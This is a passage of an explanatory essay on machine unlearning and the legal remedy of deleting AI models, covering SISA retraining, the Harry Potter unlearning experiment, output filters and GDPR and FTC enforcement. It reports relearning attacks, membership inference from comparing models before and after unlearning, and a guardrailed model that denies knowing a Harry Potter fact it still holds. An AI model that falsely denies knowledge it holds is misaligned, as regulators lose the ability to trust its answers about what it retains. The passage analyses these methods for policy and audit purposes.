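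Wilf-Townsend proposes that courts first estimate how much of a model's value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion is probably fair. If not, the court should ask whether the company acted knowingly, how much harm the model would continue to cause, and whether a less drastic remedy would work. He compares this to a building that slightly crosses a neighbour's boundary. Courts often let the building stand and make the owner pay if the mistake was innocent, the strip of land is small and demolition would be expensive.

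Kaminski doubts the first step, because one attraction of deletion was that nobody had to put a price on the data. Synthetic data would make that price even harder to estimate. In the example of the million stolen photographs, a court would have to work out what the photographs contributed to the generator, and then what the generator contributed to the recognition model.

The less drastic options include filters on a model's output, further training, licence fees and machine unlearning. Wilf-Townsend warns that unlearning does not remove information perfectly and can make the model worse at other things. A judge who chose unlearning over deletion would need a way to tell whether the data still influenced the model.

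## Whether a trained model can forget personal data

*Forget Me Not?*, Whitney's article with Hutson and Conrad, gathers the technical evidence on whether unlearning works. It is a legal review with no experiments, so it relies heavily on the papers it cites, and it misdescribes them in a few places.

Hutson and colleagues sort the methods into three groups. Structural removal rebuilds the part of a model that a record affected. Approximate retraining adjusts the finished model to weaken the record's influence. Output suppression leaves that influence in place and controls what users see.

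### The standard for exact unlearning

Training a neural network adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, a little at a time, and each adjustment depends on all the earlier ones. It is possible to check whether a row is in a database, but nobody can point to the weights in a trained network that hold one person's record.

The strictest definition of unlearning therefore compares whole models. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues note in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different models. Suppose a developer trains a thousand models without Ana's record, then trains another thousand with it and unlearns it from each. Unlearning is exact if the two collections have the same statistical distribution, so that no test can reveal which collection a given model came from. Retraining from scratch without the record always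 meets this standard. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, uses the same definition.

The standard is stricter than differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one record can change the model. That limit is never zero, because a model that no record could influence would learn nothing.

### Retraining part of the model

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a way to meet the standard with less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated). The developer splits the data into shards and trains a sub-model on each independently. The sub-models vote on each answer. When someone asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the sub-model whose shard held the record. During training, the developer also adds each shard's data one slice at a time and saves a copy of the sub-model before each new slice, so retraining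 can start from the last copy that predates the record. Slicing alone saves at most a third of the work on an average request.

With 20 equal shards, one deletion means retraining on 5% of the data. That share grows quickly as requests build up, because they fall in different shards. If K randomly chosen people request deletion at once, each shard has a (19/20)^K chance of needing no retraining, so the average number of shards to retrain is 20 × (1 − (19/20)^K).

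| Requests handled together | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 8 | 6.7 | 34% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 39 | 17.3 | 86% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

Two of these rows match experiments that Bourtoule and colleagues ran. With eight requests on shopping records, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. With 39 requests on the photograph collection ImageNet, it was only 1.36 times as fast. The share of photographs whose correct label was among the model's top five predictions also fell by 19.45 percentage points, because each sub-model was trained on too few examples of each of the 1,000 categories.

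Starting from a model already trained on public images reduced the accuracy loss considerably. But SISA then covers only the data added afterwards, so it doesn't help people whose pictures are in the public set. In the method's favour, Bourtoule and colleagues cite evidence from Google that deletion requests are rare, at around one per million records.

According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the guarantee also requires that deletion requests not depend on the model the developer has published. Privacy requests may well break this condition, since someone may ask for deletion because a chatbot repeated their address. The paper offers a variant, with shards drawn independently of one another, that restores a guarantee in such cases.

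ARCANE, a later design, splits the data by category instead of at random and trains a narrow sub-model for each category. The survey *Machine Unlearning: Solutions and Challenges* (2023) explains that ARCANE also saves training states and sorts records by how likely their owners are to want them erased. Hutson and colleagues report that on benchmark images it cut deletion time from nearly 45 minutes to about three, and lost less than a point of accuracy on the untouched categories. The design suits a face recognition system in which each category is one person, but is much less suited to a language model because a person's name can appear in text on any topic.

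Researchers are still developing SISA. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) uses it to remove whole categories from image classifiers. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Bogen, Cooper and colleagues point out a more basic obstacle for chatbots: a developer has to choose a method like SISA before training, so nobody can add it to a large model that already exists. Two of the paper's more than 30 authors, Christopher Choquette-Choo and Nicolas Papernot, helped invent SISA.

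Hutson and colleagues wrongly write that SISA's ImageNet experiment used Nvidia V100 chips, while Bourtoule and colleagues list P100s and T4s. A more serious problem is their claim that repeating a SISA deletion always produces the same weights, which would let an auditor confirm the deletion. Bourtoule and colleagues define unlearning in terms of distributions because training does not normally produce exactly the same result twice. A developer could probably make training repeatable by fixing every source of randomness, but SISA does not require that.

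### The Harry Potter experiment

Approximate retraining takes far less computation. One method, Fisher-scrubbing, estimates how much each weight matters to the model's predictions and adds noise to the most sensitive ones. Hutson and colleagues credit it with the best-known result in the field, in which a language model with seven billion weights "forgot" the Harry Potter books. This took about one GPU-hour (an hour's work by one graphics chip), compared with 184,000 for the model's original training.

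The figures are right, but *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) used fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, rather than Fisher-scrubbing. Eldan and Russinovich worked with Meta's Llama 2 and first considered penalising it whenever it correctly predicted the next word of the books. But most correct predictions have nothing to do with Harry Potter. If the text reads "Hello. My name is" and the next word is "Harry", the penalty mostly damages the model's ability to predict how people introduce themselves.

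So they worked out what a model that had never seen the books might predict instead. They trained a copy of the model further on the books, until it brought up Hogwarts at the slightest excuse. Words whose scores rose in this copy were probably tied to the books, so the researchers marked those words down:

generic score = original score − 5 × (rise in score, if any)

They also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and phrases from the books, with generic substitutes such as "Skyball" for Quidditch. They made the substitutions and recorded how the original model would continue the altered text. Combining the two methods gave them a plausible generic next word at each point in the books. They then fine-tuned the original model to predict those words when given the real text.

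When asked to name Harry Potter's two best friends, the new model answered "a talking cat and a dragon". Across 300 prompts, its score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Its largest drop on seven standard tests of general ability was from 0.440 to 0.414.

The wrong label matters because Hutson and colleagues describe Fisher-scrubbing as giving a probabilistic guarantee and later list it among the techniques a settlement could permit. The Harry Potter method gives no guarantee, and its success is not evidence that Fisher-scrubbing works on a language model.

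It is also doubtful that the model forgot Harry Potter. Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks themselves, such as "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools, and published the model so that others could look for more. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) replied that removing Harry Potter "is harder than reported". For *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), researchers questioned the model in Russian, and it correctly described Harry Potter as a character from J.K. Rowling's novels and Severus Snape as a teacher at the school of magic.

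Any encyclopedia would include these facts, so they do not show that the model retained the text of the books. But the model could still produce them, which contradicts Eldan and Russinovich's claim to have erased its ability to recall anything related to Harry Potter.

Personal data may be even harder for a model to forget, because a home address or a diagnosis usually consists of ordinary words. The books are full of invented words, which made the links easy to find, and Eldan and Russinovich expected more trouble with non-fiction.

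More recently, researchers have studied whether unlearning survives a little further training. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a 2025 paper by Chongyu Fan and colleagues on resisting "relearning attacks", in which someone briefly retrains a model to bring back the removed knowledge. The need for such defences suggests that approximate methods often hide knowledge without removing it. The survey also cites work on whether models are honest after unlearning.

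### Hiding the answer

Output suppression aims only to hide personal data. A developer can train a model to decline questions about private individuals, give it standing instructions to do so, or put a separate filter between it and the user. A company can roll out a new filter within minutes, but filters can fail, and they offer no protection once somebody has the model itself.

In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), a Llama 2 model with guardrails was asked about the device that let Hermione travel through time, and replied that it had never heard of such a thing. The paper counts this as correct unlearning. A regulator who tested only the answers could easily mistake a model whose knowledge was suppressed in this way for one that had never seen the Harry Potter books.

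Bogen and colleagues therefore treat removal and suppression as separate goals, and doubt that suppression should be called "unlearning". They also count further training of a finished model as suppression, which would move the Harry Potter method from the middle family to the last. Their division seems more useful to a court, because it separates methods that guarantee the removal of data from methods that only make certain outputs less likely.

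Suppression can work against privacy, because a company may have to keep someone's address so that the filter can recognise it and stop the model from giving it out.

### Where the law and the techniques part

Hutson and colleagues write that under Europe's right to be forgotten, any influence of the data on the model must disappear, but they take that wording from a computer science paper, not a statute or a court ruling. The right comes from Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Bogen and colleagues write that its application to trained models is still under debate.

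Suppression may be enough in some settings. In 2019 the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain results from searchers in Europe, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. The ruling may not apply to chatbots, which differ from search engines, but it makes the strict reading less certain than Hutson and colleagues suggest.

Even after exact unlearning, a model can still infer personal information about someone whose data was removed. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who retrains a model without one person's records but keeps those of many similar people. A user enters the person's address and demographic details, and the model infers something sensitive about the person's health. The person has lost some privacy even though unlearning worked exactly as defined.

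Whether this breaks the law depends partly on what the person objected to. Removing their records may resolve a complaint that the company used them without consent, but it does not resolve an objection to anyone learning about the person's health. California's privacy regulators treat inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone.

Someone also has to decide which records to remove. A person who asks a company to delete their pictures may also appear in a relative's family photo or in the background of a stranger's. Removing too few records leaves traces of the person, but the company deletes other people's data if it removes too many.

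Legal deadlines are another difficulty. Under the GDPR a company normally has a month to respond to a request, and California allows 45 days, which a company can extend to 90. Hutson and colleagues discuss collecting requests and retraining every few months or once a year. In the SISA example, handling 20 requests one at a time takes about as much computation as retraining the whole model, while handling them together takes 64% as much. A monthly batch might keep most of that reduction and meet the deadline, but an annual one would leave some people waiting nearly a year.

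Developers often train a smaller model to imitate a large one, or adapt a large one for a new product. Removing a record from the original model does not change the models already made from it, so Hutson and colleagues want companies to list those models and fix or delete each one.

Hutson and colleagues' most surprising example is that unlearning can expose the person who asked for it. Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a given record was in its training data, often by looking for unusual confidence. They report that Min Chen and colleagues showed in 2021 that comparing a model before and after unlearning can reveal who was removed, sometimes more reliably than testing the original model alone. If a clinic's model makes confident predictions about a patient in March and uncertain ones in April, an observer may guess that the patient was in the data and asked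 to be removed.

Better unlearning does not necessarily prevent this attack, because even an exact method can change the model's behaviour in the way the attacker is looking for. The attacker needs access to the model from both before and after the unlearning, which is easy to get when a developer publishes its models and harder when it keeps them on its own servers. Adding noise helps hide the difference between the two versions.

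Hutson and colleagues recommend the same comparison to auditors. They praise SISA because someone with both versions of the model can confirm a deletion, but later warn that an attacker can do the same. A regulator could reduce the risk by examining the two versions in private.

### A remedy in proportion to the harm

Hutson and colleagues propose that regulators match the remedy to the violation. If a small, identifiable part of the training data was unlawful, the company should remove that data's influence and keep the rest of the model. If unlawful data is spread throughout the model, or the company cannot separate it from the rest, the company may have to delete the model. Like Wilf-Townsend, they would also consider whether the company acted carelessly or deliberately.

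They recommend using the methods together:

- Exact unlearning is for deletions with serious legal consequences.
- Fine-tuning and similar adjustments are for narrower repairs.
- Filters handle everyday safety and catch what the other methods miss.
- Differential privacy, applied during training, limits each record's influence from the start.

During an investigation, the FTC or a state attorney general could ask what data a company used to train its model, order it to stop training on suspect data, and make it show that it can remove a person's records. A settlement would then name the permitted techniques, set a deadline, and require tests before and after removal. It could last 20 years, as many FTC orders do, and require a report for each removal.

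The best idea in the framework is its fallback, which requires a company to delete the model if it cannot remove the data. Ring's 2023 order instead excused any deletion that was technically infeasible. The fallback gives companies a good reason to keep proper records and build models that allow removal, because a company that never prepared for deletion could lose its product.

Hutson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed test for whether removal has worked. A company could fine-tune its model, pass tests it had helped choose, and keep a model that still held the data. Hutson and colleagues cite an argument by Thudi and colleagues that outsiders can audit only whether a developer ran a particular algorithm. An auditor would then be checking records of a procedure, which is worthwhile but gives little evidence of what remains in a model after fine-tuning.

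Under their plan for stronger proof, companies would provide digital fingerprints of repeatable SISA retraining. The retraining would have to be exactly repeatable, which SISA itself does not require, and the plan would not help with large models built without SISA. Exact unlearning in those models means full retraining. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, the 184,000 GPU-hours used to train the Harry Potter model would cost about $370,000. A large company could easily afford that once, but not for every request. Retraining the largest models would cost far more.

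A milder remedy also deters companies less, and Hutson and colleagues warn against companies thinking that "we can always unlearn later". Their framework keeps fines and full deletion available, so it is compatible with the punitive enforcement Hutson called for in 2024, but it gives companies more room to argue for a milder remedy.

Bogen and colleagues also see unlearning as one tool among several, but they are more pessimistic. They doubt it will ever achieve full legal compliance and want judges and policymakers to decide what counts as a reasonable best effort. Hutson and colleagues suggest that a regulator might accept a remote chance of leftover traces if the company had used the best available methods, but would probably find a violation if the model could still produce the person's exact home address.
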